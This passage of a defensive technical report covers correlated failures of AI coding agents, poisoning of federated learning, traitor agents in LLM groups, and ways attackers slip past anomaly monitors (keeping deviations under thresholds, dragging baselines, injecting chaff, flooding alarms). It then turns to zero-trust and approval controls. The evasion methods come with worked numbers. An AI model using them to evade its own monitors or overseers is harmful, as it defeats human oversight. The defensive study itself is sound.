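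About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared faults.

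Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of describing their work inaccurately. They had tested one small program and concluded only that voting might still be useful but could be less reliable than the theory predicted. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently in systems that must almost never fail, because nobody can test two programs for long enough to confirm that they fail together no more than once in a billion hours.

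In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

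Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. But most of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

The results suggest that voting did little to correct the shared mistake. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Of the possible groups, 31% contain at least two of those 18 programs. If all 18 failed on the same 419 inputs, these groups would fail on them too, which would account for almost all the group failures. A single program would have a 37.5% chance of having the fault, so a group of three would be only slightly safer.

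### Language models that make the same mistakes

The same problem appears across a wider range of programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They removed programs that failed basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. On average, 88% of single programs were fully correct, compared with 90% of groups of three and 91% of groups of five. Voting achieved only 43 to 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

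When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share fell to 27% for groups of three and 24% for groups of five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted size, which matters for security because an attacker can choose the input.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers to factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

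Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models had more distinctive failures when writing code. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, whereas a program can fail a test in many ways, so the two studies measured different things. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make votes more or less reliable.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. If $n$ forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

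$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

The three models' forecast errors have a correlation of 0.85, so together the models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation for people. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research and because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

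These experiments all measured accidental errors. A vote among nine models would not have stopped the forgery that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted in a knowledge graph, because all nine accepted it in the main test.

### Small lies in distributed learning

A similar voting problem arises when several machines train a model together. Each machine uses its own data to calculate how the model should change, and a server combines these changes, usually over thousands of rounds. If the server takes a plain average, one compromised machine can shift the model by any amount.

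Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. One such rule, the trimmed mean, discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Discarding two from each end of 50, 51, 52, 90 and 90 leaves 52. Discarding only one from each end leaves 51, 52 and 90, which average 64.3, so the server needs a good estimate of how many machines could be sending false values.

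Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects one of $n$ proposals, up to $f$ of which may be false. It adds up the squared distances from each proposal to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and selects the one with the lowest total.

Krum needs at least $2f+3$ members. With five readings and $f=2$, it would compare each reading with only one neighbour. The honest readings are each 1 away from their nearest neighbour, but the two false readings are identical, so Krum would choose 90. With seven members, it would compare each reading with three neighbours, and two identical false readings would not be enough to make it choose 90.

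In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg showed how to defeat such rules with small, coordinated changes. Honest machines make different proposals because they see different data, so if the compromised machines all shift their proposals slightly in the same direction, the false proposals can be closer to the average than some honest ones. Compromising 20% of the machines was enough to reduce an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. The attackers could also plant a hidden behaviour without reducing accuracy.

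This resembles the earlier case in which two false readings moved the median from 51 to 52. One such shift is harmless, but a model has a great many parameters, and the attacker can shift all of them in every round.

In 2021 Sai Praneeth Karimireddy, Lie He and Martin Jaggi argued that a defence has to use past rounds as well as the current one. If honest machines' proposals differ randomly, averaging each machine's proposals over 100 rounds makes those differences ten times smaller, so a steady malicious shift, which stays the same size, becomes easier to limit. This works less well if honest machines have lasting differences in their data, as a company's regional sites might.

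Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that simple defences against poisoning work well in commercial systems that train on huge numbers of phones, because an attacker can realistically control only a tiny share of them. An infrastructure operator with ten sites cannot assume this, since a single compromised site would be 10% of the total.

### Buying a majority with fake members

All these limits are based on the number of members, so they are useless if an attacker can easily create members. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur called this the Sybil attack. He argued that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources.

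If a group has ten honest members, an attacker who adds 11 fake ones controls the majority and the median. Adding five is enough to defeat guaranteed agreement through unsigned messages, which requires that fewer than a third of members be faulty, because five is a third of the new group of 15. With enough fake viewers, an attacker could also control the median that would otherwise protect Pytheas, the video-streaming optimiser.

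Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, expect malicious agents to multiply on open networks, such as those where people share computing power through public blockchains. They describe an existing system that gives members with better reputations more weight in votes. This limits the influence of new fake members, but an attacker could build a reputation by answering unimportant questions correctly and then use it to influence the vote on an important one.

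Charging for each identity makes fake members more expensive, though it favours whoever has the most money. A company that runs its own machines can decide which ones may vote, so an attacker has to compromise real machines or the service that issues their identities.

### Groups of agents with a traitor

The classical guarantees assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly, which language models do not always do. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of agents up to 50 rounds to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number, but the result had to be one that an honest member had started with.

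Without any traitors, only 41.6% of the groups succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Larger groups did worse. Telling the agents that traitors might be present, when none were, reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Adding even one traitor to eight honest agents made success much less likely. The traitors rarely made the group accept an invalid number, and usually prevented it from finishing. For an infrastructure owner, a group that cannot decide may be as harmful as one that decides wrongly, for example if it is discussing how to end an outage. The experiment covered only two small models and one type of traitor. Even so, ordinary code can calculate the median of nine numbers instantly, so there is little reason to have agents settle it by discussion.

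Discussion makes more sense when the agents have to solve a problem. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven agents could keep a consensus on mathematical problems with as many as six malicious members. This is consistent with the rule that fewer than a third may be traitors, because that rule concerns orders, which a member cannot check, whereas an agent can often check a mathematical answer for itself.

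Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested a scheme by Zheng and colleagues in which agents give more weight to answers that come with high confidence. The groups had four strong agents, two weak ones and a traitor that could increase the weight of its own answers by always claiming to be completely confident. When all the agents could communicate with each other, the strong agents' accuracy on 30 common-sense questions fell from 85% to 17%.

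Lee and colleagues proposed that each agent score the answers it receives, discard some of the lowest-scoring ones and then reconsider its own answer. With this method, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. On 100 mathematical problems, it fell from 81% to 78%, compared with 81% to 50% under the confidence scheme.

Thirty questions are a small sample, but the contrast is large. The method also needs more model calls, since seven agents make 49 of them in three rounds of discussion. It works only if the honest agents can recognise a bad answer. They might all give high scores to a false diagnosis planted in a log, because they would be checking it against the same log.

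### Disagreement as a warning

A system can also be designed to stop when its components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much for too long. On part of the Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs gave different results.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies a similar idea to automated network defence. One learned policy favours acting against threats, while another is more cautious. How much they disagree helps determine whether the system acts or calls a person. The full system raised false alarms in 1.8% of cases on a public dataset, compared with 8.4 to 11.2% for three earlier systems, but these figures don't show how much the rival policies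 contributed. Both policies also depend on the same telemetry, so false data that misled both would not make them disagree.

When programs disagree, stopping is safest if a harmless state exists, such as a red signal. Even then, an attacker who controls one of two programs can stop the trains at will. Adding a third program lets the two sound ones outvote the compromised one and keep the trains running, but two programs with the same fault can then outvote the one that is right.

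## Self-monitoring for anomalies

An owner without a second program for comparison can still compare a system with its own past. The monitor needs a baseline (a record of normal behaviour), a score for how far each new reading deviates from it, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. An attacker can keep the deviations below the threshold, shift the baseline towards abnormal behaviour, or set off so many alarms that people stop reading them.

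### Adding up small deviations

Suppose a data centre monitors the level of a cooling-water tank. Software predicts each gauge reading, and the monitor records the difference between the predicted and actual readings. These differences normally average about 3 centimetres. The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single difference exceeds 10 centimetres. This rule does not use earlier readings, so an attacker who makes every reading 7 centimetres too high never sets off the alarm.

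*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts such "stateless" tests with "stateful" ones, which remember. The most popular stateful test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. One common version is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + |r_t| - b)$$

Here $r_t$ is the latest difference and $b$ is an allowance slightly larger than the usual difference, so $S$ keeps falling back towards zero in normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a limit, then resets $S$ to zero. The table compares the two rules for a tank with an allowance of 4 and a limit of 20.

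| Difference in every reading | Single threshold of 10 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | Alarm at the first reading | Alarm at the third |
| 7 cm | No alarm | Alarm at the seventh |
| 5 cm | No alarm | Alarm at the 21st |
| 4 cm | No alarm | No alarm |

The single threshold detects large differences faster. It also catches an isolated jump of 12 centimetres, which would add only 8 to the sum, so an owner can reasonably run both. Designers usually choose the limit by simulation, because a low limit causes frequent false alarms and a high one lets attacks through.

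### The damage possible without an alarm

If every difference equals $b$, the sum never grows, as in the table's last row. The attacker can do slightly better by first filling the sum to its limit. Without an alarm, the differences over $T$ readings can add up to at most

$$bT + \text{limit}$$

Over 100 readings, that is 420 centimetres in the tank example. The single threshold alone would allow 1,000.

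The harm depends on how the software uses the readings. Suppose it corrects its estimate of the water level by a fifth of each difference, while the real level stays the same. After 100 readings, the estimate could be 84 centimetres too high under the cumulative sum, compared with 200 under the single threshold. The error would keep growing, because nothing returns the estimate to the real level. For a quantity that settles by itself, such as a room's temperature, old errors fade. If a tenth of the error disappeared at each step, a difference held at 4 would never push the estimate more than 8 units from the truth.

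Control engineers use this kind of calculation to compare detectors. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) measures how far attacks can push the estimate without raising an alarm under a cumulative sum and under a chi-squared test. The chi-squared test squares the differences and weighs them against the expected noise. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) likens planning for such worst cases to designing buildings for a thousand-year earthquake.

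The worst case requires an attacker who knows the sum's value just before the attack and can therefore fill it exactly. The 2017 characterisation points out that someone who knows only the rule's settings would need every observation since the monitor started. The attacker must also replace each reading completely, because adding a constant to a live reading leaves the gauge's random noise in place.

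*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) considers an attacker who can control the sum only on average. Such an attacker can delay the alarm by switching the attack on and off, because the sum falls during the pauses. In the tank example, five readings that are 7 centimetres off add 15 to the sum, and about 15 ordinary readings then bring it back to zero, so the attacker would be active about a quarter of the time.

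*Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) applies the worst case to detailed models of power grids, describing attacks that hold both kinds of detector exactly at their thresholds. The attacker can spread the false data over any measurements within reach if one cumulative sum covers the whole grid, but if each measurement has its own sum, they need to know the settings of every sum they target. These attacks ignore the grid's physical constraints, so checking whether the readings are consistent with one another might still expose some of them.

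The cumulative sum also ignores whether readings are too high or too low. Ordinary errors fall randomly on both sides, while an attacker trying to shift an estimate wants them all on one side. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check for one-sided errors, which prevents an attacker from holding every difference at the limit in one direction. An attacker who knows about the check can mix in some errors of the opposite sign, but these cancel part of the damage.

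### Dragging a moving baseline

Customers' behaviour changes from month to month, unlike the tank's physics, so a monitor of that behaviour usually has to update its baseline.

Suppose the ticket shop normally sees 100 failed logins a minute. After each minute, its monitor sets the new baseline to 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest count, and it raises an alarm if a count is more than 10 away from the baseline. An attacker who wants to guess passwords adds just enough failed logins to keep every count exactly 10 above the baseline. If the baseline is $B$, the update gives

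$$0.9B + 0.1(B + 10) = B + 1$$

| Minute | Baseline before | Count | Baseline after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 101 |
| 2 | 101 | 111 | 102 |
| 50 | 149 | 159 | 150 |
| 100 | 199 | 209 | 200 |

After an hour and 40 minutes, the monitor treats 200 failed logins a minute as normal. The attacker, who began with ten guesses a minute, is now making more than 100. A sudden jump to 209 would have set off the alarm at once.

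A cumulative sum with the tank's settings would catch this attack at the fourth count. But the attacker could stay 4 above the baseline instead of 10. The baseline would then rise by 0.4 a minute and reach 200 in a little over four hours.

Freezing the baseline at 100 stops the drift, because the second count, 111, would trigger an alarm. But if the shop becomes more popular and honest customers mistype 150 passwords a minute, the monitor will raise an alarm every minute until someone resets it. The owner could instead keep the moving baseline, compare it with a copy from last month, and have a person investigate when the two differ by more than 30. This limits the total drift, but someone will occasionally have to do a review when the business grows.

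### Bounds on the drift

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can move such a baseline. Their detector represents each item, such as a web request, as a point in space. It accepts a new point that lies within a fixed radius of the average of past points, then updates the average with that point. The attacker's best move is always to place a point at the edge of this radius, in the direction of the attack they want to hide.

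If the average reflects a fixed number of points, $n$, then $i$ malicious points move it by $i/n$ radii. The shop's baseline is a simple case with $n = 10$ and a radius of 10 logins, so 100 counts move it ten radii, or 100 logins. If the detector gives equal weight to every point it has ever seen, the movement is at most

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Moving the baseline ten radii would then take at least 220,000 counts, or about five months at one count a minute. But such a detector would also adapt more and more slowly to genuine changes, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

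Both results assume that the attacker supplies every new point. If a share $\nu$ of the points is malicious, the honest ones keep pulling the average back. Malicious points push it forward by $\nu/n$ per step on average, and honest points pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$, where $D$ is the distance it has already moved. The two balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who supplies 5% of the points can therefore move the average by only about 0.05 radii, however long the attack lasts, and one who supplies 20% can move it by 0.25 radii.

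This cap would not help the ticket shop, because each of its counts is a total for all customers. An attacker with even a small share of the logins can add to every total and so influence every point the monitor learns from. The cap suits monitors that score separate items from separate senders.

The calculation also assumes that the detector accepts all the honest points. Once the average has moved far enough, the detector starts to reject some of them, which weakens their pull on the average and speeds up the attack. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest watching the false-alarm rate and stopping updates when it gets too high. The owner could hold back a day's data and use it to estimate the rate before updating the detector with it.

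They tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, with 20 real exploits for the attacker to hide. Against a detector that discards the old point nearest to each new one, an attacker who supplied all the new data needed to replace only 2 to 35% of the training points. Against the simpler averaging detector, an attacker who controlled only part of the traffic was predicted to need at least 5.5% to 15.2% of it, depending on the exploit. For the hardest exploit, with the 15.2% prediction, the simulated attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

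The exploits were easy to hide because they started close to normal traffic, 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. A busy public site may be reasonably safe, since an attacker would have to send a great many requests to supply 10% of its traffic. The risk is probably higher for a little-used internal service, where 10% might be a few requests an hour.

### Teaching a network monitor to expect a flood

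Rubinstein and colleagues measured a similar attack on data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The detector they attacked looks for unusual traffic between sites. Links tend to get busy together, because the same traffic crosses several of them, and the detector learns the four main patterns from a week of measurements. It then raises an alarm when the patterns leave too much of the current traffic unexplained. (The statistical method is principal component analysis, or PCA.)

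The attacker wants to send a denial-of-service flood across the network unnoticed. During the training week, they add junk traffic, called chaff, along the route that the flood will take. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more than usual, so the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. The most effective practical version added chaff when the route was already busy, which requires the attacker to know the traffic only at the point of entry.

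*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that a detector trained on clean data missed 4% of floods. Adding enough junk traffic, or chaff, to raise average traffic on the poisoned links by 4% doubled that rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. In a slower version called "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, after which the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected. Weekly retraining helps this attacker because it makes the previous week's chaff part of what each new model treats as normal.

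Making the detector learn more patterns did not help against poisoning. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) replaced the method's measure of variation with one based on medians and changed the alarm threshold to match. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which performed about as well as the old one when there was no poisoning. Like any method based on medians, it should be weaker against chaff that is present most of the time.

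These experiments used statistical models that are simple by current standards. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* examines neural network detectors that monitor industrial control systems and keep training on live data. It presents algorithms for generating poisoned data and studies whether an attack designed for one detector also works on others. A neural network has no simple radius or average, so its owner cannot calculate a cap like Kloft and Laskov's and has to rely on experiments.

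### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A threshold that seems strict can still produce a lot of false alarms. A monitor that takes one reading a second takes 86,400 a day. If 0.1% of normal readings exceed the threshold, it raises

$$86{,}400 \times 0.001 \approx 86 \text{ false alarms a day}$$

If a monitor raises an average of 86.4 false alarms a day, reviewing them at five minutes each takes more than seven hours. If it also detects a real attack once a month, about one alarm in 2,600 is genuine, so a reviewer who dismisses every alarm will almost always be right. With 50 such monitors, the owner would get 4,320 false alarms a day.

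The owner could require three high readings in a row before raising an alarm. If readings were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every 32 years. But readings a second apart usually share their causes, such as a brief rush of customers, so the improvement would be much smaller. An attacker who knows the rule can also avoid triggering it by pausing for one second in every three.

### Alarms as a tool for the attacker

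An attacker can usually cause an alarm more easily than avoid one, since any large deviation will do. If an attacker sets off 20 extra alarms an hour, the reviewer's daily load rises from 86 alarms to 566, which would take 47 hours to read. An alarm from a real intrusion can then wait for days. Kloft and Laskov mention attackers who send large amounts of nonsense until the operator switches the detector off.

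Raising the threshold lets an attacker raise the baseline faster. If the ticket shop moves its alarm from 10 to 15 failed logins above the baseline, the attacker can raise the baseline from 100 to 200 in 67 minutes instead of 100.

Poisoned training data can also produce false alarms with no further effort from the attacker. Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* describes an attack on an open-source spam filter in which 1% of the training messages were spam full of ordinary words. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and wrongly flagged 40% of legitimate mail. Rubinstein classes this as a denial-of-service attack because a filter that blocks so much real mail is useless.

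Anyone who can set off an alarm can also trigger its automatic response. If the ticket shop blocks an address after ten failed logins, an attacker on a university network where users share one address can lock out everyone else there. An alarm can also start an automated operator, which then reads any text the attacker has planted in the logs.

Even a protection against poisoning can be misused in this way. Kloft and Laskov's detector stops updating when false alarms become too common, and they warn that setting the limit too low would leave updates switched off almost permanently. An attacker who can create deviations that look like false alarms could switch off updates deliberately. The baseline would then stop adapting, and real changes in the business would produce still more alarms.

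Grouping alarms by cause reduces the workload, because 480 alarms from one address become a single case. But an attacker with many addresses can make their alarms look unrelated, and one who knows how the grouping works can try to get a real intrusion grouped with the nuisance alarms.

### What the monitor shares with the manager

A monitor can check a manager's work only to the extent that the two depend on different things. If both read a cooling tank's level from the same gauge, a false reading misleads both. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* notes that static alarm rules give little or no protection against an attacker who reports normal values, as Stuxnet did.

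A monitor that shares a model with the system it checks can miss an attack on that model. Suppose the ticket shop uses one demand forecast both to buy capacity and to judge whether demand is abnormal. An attacker who slowly inflates the forecast makes the autoscaler buy too much capacity and makes the monitor classify the higher demand as normal.

If the monitor runs on the same machine as the manager, an attacker who takes over the machine can change the monitor's baseline, stop its alarms or replace its code. A single fault, such as a full disk, may also stop both programs. Moving the monitor to another machine solves this problem, but the monitor may still receive all its data from the compromised machine.

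An independent physical measurement reaches the monitor by another route. In the tank, a float switch wired directly to a warning light would respond when the real level was 30 centimetres too low, whatever the gauge reported. A meter on the electricity supply can check the load that servers report. If they report twice their usual load but draw no more power than before, the reports are probably false.

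A rise in power use confirms that the load is real, but an attacker's requests could still be causing it, because physical measurements don't show who caused the load or why. To investigate the cause, the ticket shop could compare its traffic with the completed sales its payment company has recorded. If requests double while sales stay flat, that suggests false demand, although the same pattern would appear when popular tickets have just sold out.

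Network links are easy to check independently because each has a router at both ends. Rubinstein and colleagues excluded falsified traffic reports from their threat model, partly because reports from neighbouring sites could contradict them and expose the compromised router. Their attacker instead sent chaff, which is real extra traffic, and both ends measured it correctly. Additional measurements therefore force an attacker to change the real system instead of just the reports, which is usually harder.

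The owner also has to test independent instruments regularly, because a float switch can stick and an attacker could disable a rarely used one long before anyone noticed. Even a working electricity meter cannot detect a small change in load. Where a second instrument is too expensive, the owner can add a secret signal to the controller's commands to at least check whether the existing sensor is responding to the plant.

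### Monitoring applications built on language models

An automated operator produces few readings as simple as a water level, so its owner first has to decide what to measure. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that owners should treat attacks on such applications as a normal part of operation and prepare to detect and investigate them. The paper bases its approach on endpoint detection and response, the established practice of continuously monitoring an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. It lists what an application should record for each of 14 kinds of threat, and what to look for in the records.

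One of these threats is telemetry tampering. In their example, a coding agent chooses software libraries according to how often each has worked before. An attacker falsely reports that a secure library fails and that a malicious one succeeds, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Zhang and colleagues propose three checks:

- comparing the events that client programs sent with those that the analysis software received;
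- looking for any customer, access key or other source that has a disproportionate effect on the results;
- reviewing changes to the settings, such as one that redefines an error response as a success.

The first check finds tampering between the sender and the analysis. It has to compare the content of events as well as their number. If clients send 1,000 results with 50 failures, and the analysis software receives 1,000 with 200 failures, the totals match but somebody has altered 150 results. The sender's record must also be out of the attacker's reach, or the attacker can change both copies. The check can't detect false results sent by the client itself, because the two records will match.

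Checking whether one source has a disproportionate influence on a score can expose a lying client. Suppose clients have sent 1,000 reports about a secure library, including 100 failures, and 90 of those failures came from one access key. Removing that key's reports shows whether the library's poor score depends on a single source. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which one source accounts for 90% of a tool's negative results. But a large, honest customer may also dominate the figures, and an attacker with 90 keys could send one false failure from each. To detect that attack, the owner would have to look for something the keys have in common, such as reports arriving at fixed intervals or from one range of addresses.

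The same idea applies to an agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which stored entries the agent consulted for each response. If the agent repeatedly consulted the same entry before giving unsafe responses, someone may have tampered with that entry. A document that turns up in many unrelated conversations is also worth checking. These records could have helped trace the false approval that passed from a customer's ticket into the ticket shop's own history. However, the check depends on some other way of recognising unsafe responses, and a well-made false fact may lead to responses that look reasonable.

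Some of the proposed checks share the weaknesses of older monitors. One measures how far a request's meaning is from that of ordinary past requests, much as Kloft and Laskov's detector measures distance from an average. If the owner keeps adding new requests to the history, an attacker can try to gradually shift what counts as ordinary by sending slightly unusual requests.

Self-monitoring can also produce many false alarms. An application that handles 10,000 requests a day and runs 40 checks on each, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, would raise about 400 false alarms a day. The paper argues for monitoring but does not report a trial of it, so an owner would need to measure the false-alarm rates on their own traffic before letting any check trigger an automatic response.

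## Distributed trust and limits on action

Monitors miss some attacks and report others late, so an owner also has to limit the harm a deceived component can do before anyone notices. Distributed trust arranges identities, evidence and permissions so that the system never accepts a report or carries out a command from one component alone. The owner needs evidence of where data came from and should divide the authority to act among several parties. The actions themselves still need limits, because the same false report may deceive every party.

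### What a signature proves

Suppose the cooling in the ticket shop's server room depends on readings from a temperature sensor. The sensor signs each reading, together with the time and a running count, using a secret key stored in a protected chip. The cooling controller checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes 24 degrees to 34 on the way, the check fails. If someone resends yesterday's reading, the signature is valid but the time and count are out of date.

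A valid signature on a temperature reading shows that a holder of the key produced the message and that nobody has altered it since, but the reading may still be wrong.

| What happens | Signature | What the reading shows |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker on the network changes the reading | Invalid | Nothing, because the controller rejects it |
| An attacker replaces the sensor's software | Valid, if the new software can use the key | Whatever the attacker chooses |
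| An intruder points a hairdryer at the sensor | Valid | The true temperature at the sensor, but not in the room |
| Radio interference distorts the sensor's voltage | Valid | A temperature that exists nowhere |
| False requests keep the servers busy | Valid | The true temperature of the room, which the attacker has raised |

Electromagnetic interference is a practical way to falsify sensor readings. In 2019 Yazhou Tu and colleagues used it to shift the readings of temperature sensors, including those in an infant incubator. Signing the readings does not prevent this, because the sensor signs the number only after converting it from a voltage that the interference has already altered. A second sensor across the room would expose someone heating the first with a hairdryer, but it would not expose the false requests.

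Signed readings are still rare in industrial plants. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and other US agencies. The agencies generally consider signing more important than encryption, which can delay time-critical messages. They add that an expired certificate need not stop a plant if the messages remain readable. But the plant can keep running only if the controller accepts messages it can no longer verify, which could include messages from an attacker.

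Several modern industrial protocols have secure versions, which owners often leave switched off to keep older equipment working. If equipment doesn't support a secure version, the agencies suggest sending its traffic through a gateway that adds the protection. An attacker on the wire between the sensor and the gateway can still change readings.

### Attestation and records of origin

Device attestation proves which software a machine is running, so it can expose an attacker who has replaced a sensor's program. When the machine starts, a protected chip records a fingerprint of each program before it runs. A checking program later sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprints together with that number. The checking program then compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The random number prevents an attacker from passing off an old answer as a new one.

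The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends that AI agents also prove they are running the expected code. This check would catch an impostor but not an automated operator misled by a false diagnosis in a log, because that operator is still running the code its owner approved. A poisoned model would also pass if the owner recorded its fingerprint after the poisoning. A fingerprint taken at start-up may also stay the same when an attacker takes over a program that is already running.

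Records of origin show who supplied each piece of data and which programs have changed it. The agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used and what it retrieved, and having the agent give sources for the main points of its answer.

These records are probably most useful after an attack. If the ticket shop discovers that a sensor has been wrong for a month, it can list the decisions that used those readings and the models trained on them. Without records, the owner has to suspect every decision and model from that month.

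The owner of a library of agent-written skills could use the same method to delete every skill that the agent wrote after reading a malicious one. This would also delete many harmless skills, because an agent reads several skills for a task, and if even one were malicious, whatever the agent wrote next would be suspect.

An attacker who controls an agent will want to change its logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in isolated areas with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

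### One identity and a narrow permission for each agent

A zero-trust system is designed as if an attacker were already inside the network. It checks the identity, context and risk of each request instead of trusting anything inside.

The agencies give a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Under the principle of least privilege, each component has only the access its task requires. The agent could then write only where software is stored, so it could not delete the logs, however persuasive the request was.

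The agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and to be listed in a register, which the owner regularly compares with the agents actually running. If ten agents share one key, anyone who steals it gets the combined rights of all ten, and the owner cannot tell from the logs which agent acted.

Permissions should also be short-lived. In another of the agencies' examples, a customer support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on that first check. The agencies recommend fresh proof of identity before every privileged action, and credentials that expire when the job ends.

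In the Cline case, someone used a surviving credential on 17 February 2026, about two weeks after the failures that may have been traces of its theft. If it was stolen then, a credential that expired after an hour would have been useless by 17 February. But an attacker who knew about the limit could have acted at once, and one who still controlled the agent could have waited for the next credential.

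All of this is harder in a plant with old equipment. CISA and its partners note that operators may share privileged accounts and that some devices cannot check identities. They recommend checking identities instead at a jump host, a well-protected machine that all remote users must pass through. They also insist on "break-glass" accounts for emergency access, with limited lifetimes and strict auditing. If temporary permissions take too long to get, staff may find unofficial ways around them.

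The agentic AI guidance recommends a central service that checks every request as it happens, which can conflict with the OT guidance's recommendation that each part of a plant be able to keep running without outside networks. If the link to the central service fails, the plant must either refuse legitimate commands or accept unchecked ones.

MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports that Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, suggested registering contractors locally in advance as one remedy. But a local register can be out of date, so an attacker whose access the owner has just withdrawn might keep it by cutting the link before the update arrives.

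### Approval by k of n parties

An owner can require approval from at least $k$ of $n$ parties before a change goes ahead. For example, removing the ticket shop's limit on page loads might take signatures from any two of the repair agent, the security officer and the head of operations. The program that makes the change acts only if it has two valid signatures on exactly the same change.

An attacker needs $k$ keys to force a change through and $n-k+1$ keys to block one.

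| Rule | Keys needed to force a change | Keys needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring everyone's approval is the best protection against harmful changes, but one stolen or lost key can then delay an urgent repair.

These numbers count keys, but an attacker may not need to steal each key separately. If one administrator can reset all three accounts, that administrator's password is enough to force a change. If one supplier provides the signing software, a malicious update to it can sign for everybody. Two agents that run on the same model may both accept a misleading message, and using different models is only a partial remedy. Approvers who rely on the same log also share its errors.

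The owner can look for such weaknesses by listing, for each approver, who can reset its key, who updates its software, which model it uses and where its information comes from. Anything listed for $k$ approvers may be able to force a change alone. The list will not include connections the owner does not know about, such as a cloud provider that two suppliers share.

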